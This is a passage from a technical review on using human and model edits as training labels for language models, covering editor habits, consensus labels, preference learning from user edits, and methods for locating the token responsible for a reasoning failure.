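More editing didn't clearly produce better translations. Across all four conditions, the fast translators changed 3–11% of characters, depending on language and type of text, and the others changed 9–23%. But Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and the improvement in quality. Much of the extra editing may therefore have been habit, although the quality scores may be too coarse to show small improvements.

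Each translator in *QE4PE* corrected each text only once, so its data can't show whether differences between translators come from habit or chance. Kreutzer and colleagues' study included repeated corrections by the same people, which make it possible to tell the two apart, at least for the amount of editing. People agreed much more with their own earlier corrections than with other people's, so a good part of the variation between correctors was stable.

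### What highlights do to edits

The Italian translators changed 5% of characters without highlights and 12–16% with them, while the Dutch translators changed 14% without highlights and 9–11% with them. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may contribute to this difference. But the Dutch baseline comes from only three people, including the one who changed 19% and 32%. The other two changed about 9% on average, similar to the Dutch groups with highlights.

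Sarti and colleagues then tested whether highlights affect where people edit. They calculated how many times more likely an edit was inside highlighted text than outside it. They did this for translators who saw the highlights, then used the same highlights to do it for translators who hadn't seen any.

| Source of highlights | Italian, seen | Italian, unseen | Dutch, seen | Dutch, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
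| Earlier translators' edits | 4.62 | 6.00 | 4.33 | 2.55 |
| Model uncertainty | 2.27 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 1.83 |
| XCOMET | 2.00 | 3.50 | 3.43 | 2.33 |

The highlights that translators did not see all scored higher than random ones, which scored 1.1 to 1.2, so they point to text that people tend to change anyway. When the Dutch translators saw the highlights, their edits shifted towards the highlighted text. The Italian translators edited more everywhere when they saw highlights. Those who saw highlights based on earlier edits changed about 8% of the text outside the highlights, while those who saw none changed 3% of the same text. If a writing tool flags words, a diff of its users' edits will partly reflect the flags.

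The six translators who worked without highlights fixed an average of 44% of the 13 planted errors, compared with 60–63% in the other groups. All six left the same three of the four wrong acronyms uncorrected, one noticed that two numbers had been swapped, and three restored a "no" whose omission had reversed a medical finding. The uncertainty highlights covered all 13 errors in both languages, but the translators who saw them missed 40%. So there are some serious errors that most readers would not fix.

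The error markings for 148 of the passages show how quality changed. The table gives the average number of errors per translator.

| Version | Italian, major | Italian, minor | Dutch, major | Dutch, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 55 | 95 | 39 | 95 |
| No highlights | 19 | 79 | 24 | 77 |
| Earlier translators' edits | 6 | 38 | 32 | 88 |
| Model uncertainty | 42 | 77 | 18 | 66 |
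| XCOMET | 28 | 71 | 30 | 104 |

Every group reduced the number of major errors, but no kind of highlight beat editing without highlights in both languages. With three people per group, individual differences could explain much of this. The Dutch XCOMET group left as many errors in total as the machine translation had. Major errors fell, but complaints about readability rose from 28 to 47. Translators may mark phrasing as a style error because they would have worded it differently.

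### Consensus labels

The highlights from earlier edits are consensus labels, based on corrections that three translators per language made independently. Sarti and colleagues labelled a span a minor error if two of the three had changed it and a major error if all three had, reasoning that more people notice a critical error than a minor one.

Using several editors can filter out individual habits. Suppose that 10% of words are wrong, and that each editor independently changes 80% of the wrong words and 20% of the acceptable ones. These figures are invented, but they give a single editor about the same edit precision as the upper limits from HJQE.

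| Words labelled as errors | Edit precision | Edit recall |
|---|---|---|
| Changed by one editor | 31% | 80% |
| Changed by at least two of three | 49% | 90% |
| Changed by all three | 88% | 51% |

Requiring two of the three editors to agree improves both measures. Requiring all three to agree removes nearly all the unnecessary edits but also loses almost half of the errors. The loss is greater for subtle errors. If each editor independently has a 44% chance of catching an error, which is the average for the planted errors, the chance that all three catch it is about 9%.

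The calculation also assumes that the editors' habits are independent. If all three dislike the passive voice, every use of it gets labeled as a major error.

Consensus didn't predict other people's edits very well. Translators who saw no highlights changed only 18% of the characters in the Italian consensus spans and 28% in the Dutch ones. These rates are above chance but little or no better than those for XCOMET's flags on the same edits. Both sets of rates would be higher if they counted words instead of characters. The consensus labels covered 11 of the 13 planted errors in Dutch but only 5 in Italian.

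### Several correctors of the same sentence

Editors also disagree when correcting grammar, where habit should matter less. A common test is to have a second person proofread sentences that someone else has already corrected. In *UA-GEC* (2021), a collection of corrected Ukrainian texts, two annotators left 64% and 75% of each other's corrected sentences unchanged. The paper also cites 37% and 59% for English and 69% and 91% for Russian. *Czech Grammar Error Correction with a Large and Diverse Corpus* (2022) reports an average of 83% for Czech, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

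These figures overstate agreement about where to edit, because a proofreader may accept a correction even if they would have changed different words. *ErAConD* (2021), which presents a set of corrected chat dialogues, notes that many ungrammatical sentences have several acceptable corrections, which makes the usual agreement measures uninformative.

*Inherent Biases in Reference based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2018) collected dozens of different corrections of a single sentence about the risk of inheriting a disease. Some people wrote that relatives "may have the same chance" of having it, while others chose "possibility", "probability" or "at risk". Each version can produce a different diff. If editors choose randomly, these differences average out over many sentences, but a small dataset with one correction per sentence will be noisy.

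### Professional writers editing AI prose

Creative writing has few plain errors, so taste matters more. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), 18 trained writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs written by three language models. They selected any span they wanted to improve, rewrote it and assigned it to one of seven categories, such as cliché or awkward phrasing.

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. The overlap between their spans was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.23 when the categories also had to match. These writers agreed more than the annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, whose agreement on exact spans was negligible, but the overlap measure also counts partial matches.

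Even when the writers edited the same words, they changed them in different ways. One paragraph described numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One writer called this a cliché and shortened it to "The numbers stared back". Another called it redundant and deleted it. The third also saw a cliché but wrote a new image, with the numbers "barreling over one another". A diff would mark the original phrase as removed each time, but a model would learn a different style from each edit.

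These edits reflected more than private taste. In a later test, 12 of the writers ranked versions of paragraphs they hadn't edited, without knowing who had written or edited them. The human-edited version had an average rank of about 1.5 out of 3, compared with 2.5 for the unedited one. Professional writers evidently share some taste, so whether something is a defect or a habit depends on who is judging. Most fiction editors would remove a cliché, but few people would mark one as an error in a medical note.

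Other edits supply information that only the writer has, rather than fixing an error or reflecting taste. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited a model's drafts to match their own style. Some mostly changed existing words, while others added new text. They reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, and one edit replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". A general model couldn't have known which was right, so a penalty on "Zoom" would teach it nothing useful.

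### Habits of model editors

Many of the training methods described earlier use a language model as the editor. If one model makes all the edits with one prompt, the dataset is like Anna's, and the model's editing tendencies appear in every label.

An editor's habits can be strong. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, along with expert feedback and the students' own revisions. Three models received the same drafts and feedback. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. The students' revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

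The feedback, which also covered claims and evidence, may have led to some of these changes. But the models changed the emotional tone even more without feedback. Instructions to fix only grammar didn't reliably prevent changes in meaning. One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The model removed "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

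*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about style. It examined edits that three models, given 31 prompts, made to 1,000 human documents of five kinds. The difference may come from the variety of texts and prompts, since Abdulhai and colleagues used five types of instruction and essays on one topic. A model may have no single editing style across all tasks and still have a stable one for a particular prompt, which is enough to bias training data.

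Prompts can make a model edit less, but it then misses more errors. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models on learners' sentences. Telling Qwen3-8B to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase raised its precision against human corrections from 45% to 56%, but lowered its recall from 47% to 28%. Recall fell by 6 to 22 points across the seven models. Labels from a more restrained editor are therefore more reliable for the words it changes, but it leaves more errors unchanged.

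Examples of good corrections restored some of the recall for six of the models. Putting several sentences in one prompt also made models edit less, which Karpo and Chernodub tentatively attribute to attention being spread more thinly. With a refined prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an $F_{0.5}$ of 78.32 on the BEA-19 test, close to the 78.70 of the best single model trained for the task. That model, from *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), was trained on a gradually increasing share of sentences that needed no edits.

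Warning a model about overcorrection may not be enough. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) gave a model an overcorrected and an undercorrected version of each sentence, marked the changes and asked for something in between, but this made the results worse. The paper's own method, which lets a model overcorrect and then removes unnecessary edits, worked better.

A limit on edit distance is another possible safeguard, but it controls only the amount of editing. Changing "cuts" to "lowers" counts as one edit, the same as changing 2012 to 2015. A strict limit could allow the stylistic change and reject a longer factual correction.

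Karpo and Chernodub also mention a method that samples several corrections from a model and keeps the edits that most of them share. This resembles consensus labels, except that all the votes come from the same model. Voting therefore removes chance edits but keeps any edit that the model habitually makes in every sample.

### When habit is the target

A personal writing assistant should learn its user's editing habits. If Anna always rewrites the passive, an assistant that stops using it saves her work, whether or not the passive was wrong.

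*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes PRELUDE, a framework that assumes a hidden preference drives all of a user's edits. The preference can depend on the situation. For example, a user may prefer an informal style for emails to friends and a formal one for emails to colleagues. The aim is to reduce the total edit distance between the assistant's drafts and the user's final versions.

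CIPHER doesn't change the language model's weights and instead keeps a written record of preferences. For each new task, it finds the most similar past tasks, combines the preferences recorded for them and adds the result to the prompt. If the user then edits the draft by more than a set distance, the model writes a description of the preference that best explains the changes. Otherwise, CIPHER records the preference it just used. The user can read and correct these descriptions, which would be hard to do with thousands of token weights.

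Gao and colleagues tested this over 200 rounds with GPT-4 as the user. GPT-4 followed a different set of preferences for each type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles. The table gives the total edit distance in tokens.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
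| True preferences given | 6,573 | 1,851 |

For summaries, learning one preference for all situations was worse than learning none. Even a single user's preferences can do harm when a model applies them in the wrong situation.

When Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate a user and asked it to edit drafts directly, it always made changes, even to drafts that already matched the user's preferences. They solved this by first asking GPT-4 whether the draft was satisfactory and requesting an edit only if it wasn't.

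Misra and colleagues fine-tune the model on edits instead. Their theory defines quality through the user's behaviour. Let $q(y'\mid x,y)$ be the probability that the user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi^*$ be the ideal policy for that user. They assume that

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

If the user is three times as likely to edit draft B into draft A as to edit A into B, the ideal policy writes A three times as often as B. The equation does not distinguish edits that fix errors from edits that reflect the user's taste.

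It gives an unhelpful result when applied to Anna and Ben together. Each draft is equally likely to reach either editor, and Anna makes passive drafts active while Ben makes active drafts passive. The ratio is therefore 1, so the ideal policy uses both forms equally often, and each editor still has to rewrite half the drafts they receive. Separate models would avoid this, because both would learn to write 2015 and each would learn its own editor's preferred form.

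Misra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on edits by simulated users. A strong user applied every preference in each edit, while a weak user applied only some. All tests used the strong user. For summaries, the untrained model's responses needed 0.95 edits per word. After training on the strong user's edits, the rate fell to 0.54 with imitation and 0.21 with imitation and DPO combined, but rose to 1.08 with DPO alone. With the weak user's edits, imitation barely lowered the rate, to 0.93, while the combination lowered it to 0.36. For emails, DPO alone did better than the combination, whichever user's edits the model was trained on.

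They then replaced the simulated user with a different language model that had the same preferences. The results were similar, so the trained models had mostly learned the stated preferences rather than the quirks of the model that made the edits. Both studies simulate users whose instructions concern only style and format, so they don't test whether an assistant can adopt a user's habitual phrasing, such as "halves stroke risk", without also adopting the user's factual errors, such as a wrong date.

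## Is the changed token the one that caused the failure?

Even an editor who changes only what is wrong can mark tokens for a penalty that did not cause the failure, because one early mistake can force others later. This is a problem for premise 3, that the changed token is the responsible one. Which token is responsible can also depend on whether the rest of the text is regenerated or held fixed.

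### One slip and its consequences

Suppose a school buys 5 boxes of 8 pencils and 6 boxes of 14 pens, then gives 2 items to each of 3 teachers. Asked how many items are left, a model writes this (invented) solution:

> Step 1: 5 × 8 = 40 pencils
> Step 2: 6 × 14 = 74 pens
> Step 3: 3 × 2 = 6 items given away
> Step 4: 40 + 74 = 114 items
> Step 5: 114 − 6 = 108 items left

The only miscalculation is in step 2, which gives 6 × 14 as 74 instead of 84. Steps 4 and 5 add correctly but start from a wrong input, so the final answer is 108 instead of 118. If the rest of the text stays as written, the smallest edit that gives the right answer is changing "108" to "118". If the model rewrites everything after the change, correcting any one of the wrong numbers is usually enough.

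| Edit | Numbers marked as changed | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | "108" | 114 − 6 = 118 is false |
| Step 2 only | "74" in step 2 | Steps 4 and 5 still use 74 |
| Full repair | "74" twice, "114" twice, "108" | Nothing |

The full repair gives poor labels, even though it is the most careful edit. SALT would lower the probability of "114" after "40 + 74 =", where it is the correct sum. FIGA's confidence filter makes this worse, because it would exempt a rare slip like "74" and penalise the correct sums. Editing only the answer raises the probability of "118" after "114 − 6 =", which equals 108. Edit precision doesn't help to choose between these edits, because the full repair scores 5/5 if every false number counts as an error and 1/5 if only the miscalculation does.

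### Undoing one edit at a time

Grammar can link edits too. If the stroke article covers two drugs, an editor might correct "The drug was approved" to "The drugs were approved", changing "was" to "were" only because the noun became plural.

One test that doesn't rely on the editor's judgement is to undo each edit separately and rescore the text. Goto, Vasselli and Watanabe (2024), in *Improving Explainability of Sentence-level Metrics via Edit-level Attribution for Grammatical Error Correction*, compared this with applying each edit alone to the original. Suppose a metric gives the original 0.6, "The drugs was approved" 0.5, "The drug were approved" 0.2, and the full correction 1.0. The changes in score are then:

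| Test | "drug" to "drugs" | "was" to "were" |
|---|---|---|
| Apply this edit alone | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Full correction minus the version without this edit | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Average over both orders | +0.35 | +0.05 |

Alone, both edits look harmful, yet undoing either one also does harm. Each edit needs the other, so whichever comes second gets the credit for fixing the sentence. Averaging over all orders removes this dependence. The result is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. For $N$ edits and a metric $M$, the share of edit $i$ is

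$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{N!}\sum_{o}\Big[M\big(P_i(o)\cup\{i\}\big)-M\big(P_i(o)\big)\Big]$$

where $o$ runs over all orders of the edits and $P_i(o)$ contains the edits that come before $i$ in that order. In the example, the noun gets 0.35 of the total gain of 0.4, which seems right.

Undoing each of the $N$ edits once takes $N$ extra scores, but the Shapley value requires a score for each of the $2^N$ combinations of edits. Goto and colleagues found this impractical beyond about 11 edits. ChatGPT's revisions for FIGA averaged 39 edit operations, and 39 edits have about 550 billion combinations. Sampling $T$ orders in which to apply the edits reduces the number of scores to about $TN$.

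The signs of the Shapley values agreed with human corrections for about 70% of edits, and more often for edits with larger values. But the results depend on the metric. Changing a learner's "u" to "you" had a value of +0.066 under one metric and −0.361 under another.

The undo test also can't show where the arithmetic error began, because it holds the other words fixed. Changing step 2 therefore doesn't change steps 4 and 5. If the score is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, all the credit goes to changing "108". If every line must also be true, the solution scores 1 only after all five edits. Whichever edit comes last then gets all the credit, and averaging over every order gives each edit a Shapley value of 1/5.

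### Resampling before and after a token

The resampling test lets the rest of the text change. A program cuts the solution off just before a token, has the model finish it many times and counts the right answers. It then does the same from just after the token. Let $V$ be the probability that the model reaches a right answer from a given point. The token's effect is

$$\delta_t=V(x,y_{\le t})-V(x,y_{<t})$$

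With $N$ continuations from each point, the estimate of $V$ is the share that succeed. For the school's solution, the values might look like this:

| Token | $V$ before | $V$ after | $\delta_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "74" in step 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| "74" in step 4 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| "114" in step 4 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| "114" in step 5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| "108" | 0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |

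This attributes nearly all of the failure to the miscalculation. The small drops afterwards reflect missed chances to notice it. The effects add up to the full drop from 0.90 to 0.

However, a mistake that the model makes nearly every time gets almost no blame, because the value before a token is an average over everything the model might write next, weighted by probability. The values in the table are for a model that rarely writes "74". Suppose the model instead writes "74" in 95% of attempts, with a success rate of 0.10 after "74" and 0.90 after "84". The value before the number is then 0.14, so writing "74" lowers it by only 0.04.

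The test also takes a lot of compute. Testing every position in a solution of $T$ tokens, with $N$ continuations per position, requires generating about $NT^2/2$ tokens, or 2.9 million when $T = 300$ and $N = 64$. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this with a binary search that starts from the middle step. If any continuation from there succeeds, the search moves to the second half; otherwise, it moves to the first. With $M$ steps, it tests about $\log_2 M$ positions instead of $M$. But the search assumes that a model never recovers from an error, and many models now do.

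### Critical tokens and cliff tokens

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) generated 64 continuations after every token of 200 wrong solutions, half to school-level problems (GSM8K) and half to competition problems (MATH). They define the critical token as the first one after which no continuation succeeds and the success rate stays below 5% after every later token.

In 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions, the critical token was not the one that people had marked as the error. In GSM8K, the critical token came before the marked error 33 times and after it 32 times. In MATH, it came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times.

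A critical token can come before any wrong number appears. In one example, the model wrote "owed" where "paid" would have kept the solution on track. A critical token can also come late, because the definition requires the success rate to reach zero. In the school's solution, it would probably be "108", long after the actual mistake. A third of the critical tokens in GSM8K were function words or punctuation marks, which an editor would have little reason to change.

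When Lin and colleagues made the model choose a different token at the critical position, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, and more than 90% of the problems had at least one success in 64 attempts. The solutions could therefore still be saved at that point, but the position may not be special, since other early positions may offer the same chance. Testing this requires a comparison with other positions, which *Finding the Cracks* (2026) includes for a method that uses paraphrases to find such tokens with less compute. On 100 wrong solutions, replacing the tokens it found raised accuracy significantly more than replacing random ones.

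Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, look for the drop itself. A token is a cliff if the estimated success rate falls by more than

$$0.1+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{N}+\frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{N}}$$

where $\hat p_{t-1}$ and $\hat p_t$ are the estimates before and after the token and $N$ is 64. The square root is the standard error of the difference, so a noisier estimate needs a larger drop. Testing seven models on 230 maths problems took 4,047 GPU-hours, about two and a half per solution, and found 709 cliffs.

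To check the cliffs, Ko and colleagues took wrong solutions with at least one cliff and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first one. For Llama-3.1-8B on school-level problems, 60% of the continuations from just before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% from just after it. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 38% and 36%, but they were based on only four solutions.

Between 9% and 48% of the cliffs, depending on the model, must be sampling noise, because they occur at tokens to which the model gave a probability above 0.99. If a token has probability $p$, the value before it is $p$ times the value after it, plus at most $1-p$ from all the alternatives. The true drop therefore can't exceed 0.01, while the threshold is never below 0.18. When the true success rate is about one half, chance alone produces a drop above the threshold at roughly 3 in 1,000 positions, and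 a solution can have hundreds of tokens. Ko and colleagues call these cases deterministic cliffs and found that training against them helped less than training against the other kinds. They attribute this to the difficulty of changing a near-certain choice, but noise would explain it too.

Even the real cliffs aren't necessarily errors. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one, but neither token was the miscalculated number. After the model wrote "But wait" and started checking its work, the rate rose to 0.80. Of the 358 solutions with a cliff, 32% ended with the right answer.

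Training on critical tokens gives modest gains. Because resampling takes about 580,000 extra tokens per GSM8K solution, Lin and colleagues approximate it with two models, one trained on right solutions and one on wrong ones. Tokens to which the second model assigns a much higher probability than the first does get more weight in the rejected response of a DPO pair. Three models trained this way solved an average of 77.2% of GSM8K problems and 33.4% of MATH problems, compared with 75.4% and 32.3% for the best alternative. However, the method used twice the learning rate of the alternatives, and Lin and colleagues did not test it with the weights shuffled among the tokens.

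### Responsible steps and wrong steps

Resampling is also a common way to label steps for process reward models. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object that resampling measures the chance of future success rather than whether a step is correct. A model can reach the right answer after a wrong step, or fail after a correct one.

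Researchers trained reward models on three kinds of labels and tested them on finding the first wrong step in a solution. The model trained on 860,000 solutions labelled by resampling scored 40.1 out of 100. Training on the same solutions with each step labelled by a language model raised the score to 46.5, and training on 264,000 human-labelled solutions gave 56.5. Resampling and the language model agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of cases.

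This is strong evidence against using resampling to find wrong steps, but it matters less for premise 3. The test measures agreement with people about which steps are incorrect, whereas a token that causes a failure, like "owed", may be acceptable in itself. Finding the incorrect step is necessary for explaining mistakes to a reader, but training a policy to succeed requires measuring the effect on success.

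### Replacing a single step

Resampling compares a step with what the model would otherwise have written, whereas an edit supplies a better alternative. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. A model compares its own wrong solution with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and replaces only that step. It then continues from the replacement without seeing the reference. Like RLMEC, *InT* targets the first wrong step because later errors often follow from it.

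They tested this on 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, with 32 continuations per problem.

| Continue from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| After the wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.073% | 31 |
| After the replacement | 1.56% | 80 |
| After a replacement written without the reference | 0.17% | 47 |
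| After a replacement by a 30-billion-parameter model | 2.87% | 101 |

The first two rows are nearly identical, so the resampling test would assign almost no blame to the wrong step, even though replacing that step made success about 20 times as likely. On problems that a model can hardly ever solve, a good edit can locate a wrong step that resampling misses, because the model doesn't produce the better step by itself.

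It is less clear that the location mattered. The replacement brings in information from the reference solution, and Yang and colleagues didn't test inserting the same information at a different step. They discarded replacements that contained the final answer, but a useful idea could help at almost any step. Without the reference, the gain nearly disappears. On another set of 176 problems, the model succeeded 2.4% of the time when given its own correct steps and the opening of the reference solution as a hint, compared with 3.1% with a replaced step.

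They trained the model by ordinary imitation of the correct steps and the replacement, leaving out everything after it. On 235 training problems, the success rate was 7.7%. Training on the replacement alone lowered it to 2.9%, and keeping the correct steps but also including the text after the replacement lowered it to 2.3%. FIGA gives no weight to the unchanged text before an edit, but imitating it helped here because the model needs to learn the steps that make the replacement relevant.

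Using resampling to check the replacements, and keeping only those from which at least one of 32 continuations succeeded, raised the success rate after training from 5.1% to 7.7%. Checking a proposed edit this way also takes much less compute than testing every token. The five changed numbers in the school's solution would need 640 continuations, 64 from each side of each change.

### Errors planted on purpose

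*Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RISE, a method that plants errors in correct solutions, much as Fu and colleagues did with image captions. A model solves a problem several times, and RISE keeps one solution with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. The same model then edits steps of the correct solution to add errors such as a miscalculation, a swapped number or a missing term. Each edit changes about ten tokens, and a limit on Levenshtein distance removes larger rewrites.

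DPO then compares each correct step with its broken version, given the same correct steps before it. In the school's solution, the pair would be "6 × 14 = 84" and "6 × 14 = 74". The later sums aren't part of the comparison, so training can't penalise them. The error's location is known because the error was introduced there, provided that the original step was correct. Xu and colleagues check only the final answer and assume that nearly all the steps leading to it are right.

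Training also includes the ordinary pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, plus a term that keeps the correct text likely. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved, followed by the percentage for MATH.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 / 52.2 | 84.0 / 48.3 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 88.3 / 58.2 | 86.8 / 49.9 |
| Planted errors only | 88.0 / 58.1 | 86.6 / 50.3 |
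| Both (RISE) | 88.4 / 59.9 | 87.9 / 51.0 |

Training on planted errors alone works about as well as training on ordinary pairs, in which nobody has located the error. Adding planted errors to ordinary pairs gains between 0.1 and 1.7 points. Planting more errors didn't always help, and Qwen2-7B did best with one per problem. So even when the error's location is known, most of the improvement comes from something ordinary DPO also provides. However, an analysis of the remaining mistakes found that RISE reduced the number of wrong substitutions and missing terms, while ordinary DPO did not.

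One possible reason for the small gain is that planted errors differ from natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They inserted errors into correct solutions, followed each error with an admission and the right step, and trained three small models to produce both.

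The trained models still struggled with natural errors, even though the planted errors looked realistic. For multiplication, the program that made the planted errors could reproduce at least 95% of the models' own errors exactly. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors but 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of its natural errors on multiplication but corrected only 40%.

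The same wrong number can be easy or hard to spot depending on where it appears. A program that plants errors at random mostly puts them where the model could have found the right number. The model's own errors occur where its calculation goes wrong, so when it checks its work, it may get the same wrong result. This fits another finding by Wu and colleagues, that when a model's output acknowledged a mistake but failed to correct it, the output almost always repeated the original step.

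This experiment isn't a direct test of RISE, because it was about noticing errors and RISE trains a model to avoid them. RISE also has the model choose its own errors, which may make them more natural. But when Wu and colleagues prompted language models to choose their own errors, the models often made implausible mistakes or announced them. It would be useful to measure how likely the model was to make each planted error without being asked, since using DPO to reduce the probability of a mistake the model would never have made does little for its accuracy.

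### Reward models as value functions

Nikulkov (2026) makes the strongest general objection to edit-derived labels in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. He argues that when a language model edits responses to create token labels, the labels' quality is "upper-bounded by these models' abilities to perform surgical edits".

In the school's solution, the full repair contains no unnecessary changes, yet four of its five labels fall on consequences of the error. This suggests that even a perfect editor can't avoid the problem when the corrected text has to be consistent.

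Nikulkov's alternative needs only ordinary preferences between whole responses. A standard reward model learns to give a meaningful score at the last token, and its outputs at earlier tokens are mostly noise. He trains the output at every token to predict the final score:

$$r(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\mid x,y_{\le t}\big]$$

Two penalties added to the usual loss encourage this: the squared difference between each token's output and the final score, and the squared difference between neighbouring outputs. The effect of a token is then $r(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y_{<t})$. This is the resampling formula with a learned estimate in place of the continuations, so one pass through the network gives the effect of every token in the response.

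In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but has 10 instead of 8. The model's output falls sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as correct numbers follow. A standard reward model's output fluctuates throughout.

The method also makes reward models better at judging partial responses. Given only the first half of two responses, a standard reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better one 51% of the time, compared with 85% for Nikulkov's version. Accuracy rose from 60% to 89% with the largest model, Qwen3-32B, but only from 52% to 58% with Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy on complete responses stayed about the same.

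These results don't show that the method locates errors better than edits do. Nikulkov doesn't compare it with an edit-based reward model, and judging half a response is much easier than finding the word that made it wrong. On the test Zhang and colleagues used, in which models must find the first wrong step, an 8-billion-parameter version of the method scored 44.9, slightly above other methods trained only on outcomes. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on labelled steps scored 78.3, partly because of its size.

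In PPO, the new reward model could replace the separate value model, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%. The resulting policies were no better, with a language model judge preferring the new policy in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 34.3%. Nikulkov acknowledges that the reward model's outputs only approximate the expected score, and that an expected outcome differs from the quality of the text so far.

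### Writing without an answer key

Nearly all the evidence for resampling comes from maths, where a program can check the final answer. A program could also check some parts of ordinary writing. For the stroke sentence, it could generate 64 continuations after "The drug was approved in" and count how many give 2015. But no program can check whether a sentence is clear or whether a claim needs a limit such as "in adults under 65".

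A reward model could score the continuations instead, as Nikulkov's method does in effect. The test would then find whichever words lower the reward model's score. Resampling can show which token led to an outcome, but not that the outcome was a failure. For example, if the reward model had learned Anna's dislike of the passive voice, the test would identify "was approved" as the cause of a bad sentence.

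A single score also combines several problems. The stroke sentence has a wrong year, a missing limit and, in one editor's opinion, too many words. Continuations that fix the year may still leave out the limit, so a test of overall success could miss the effect of "2012". Each problem would need its own check, and somebody would first have to identify the problems. An editor who changes 2012 to 2015 has already done part of that work, because the edit shows what was wrong and how to test for it.
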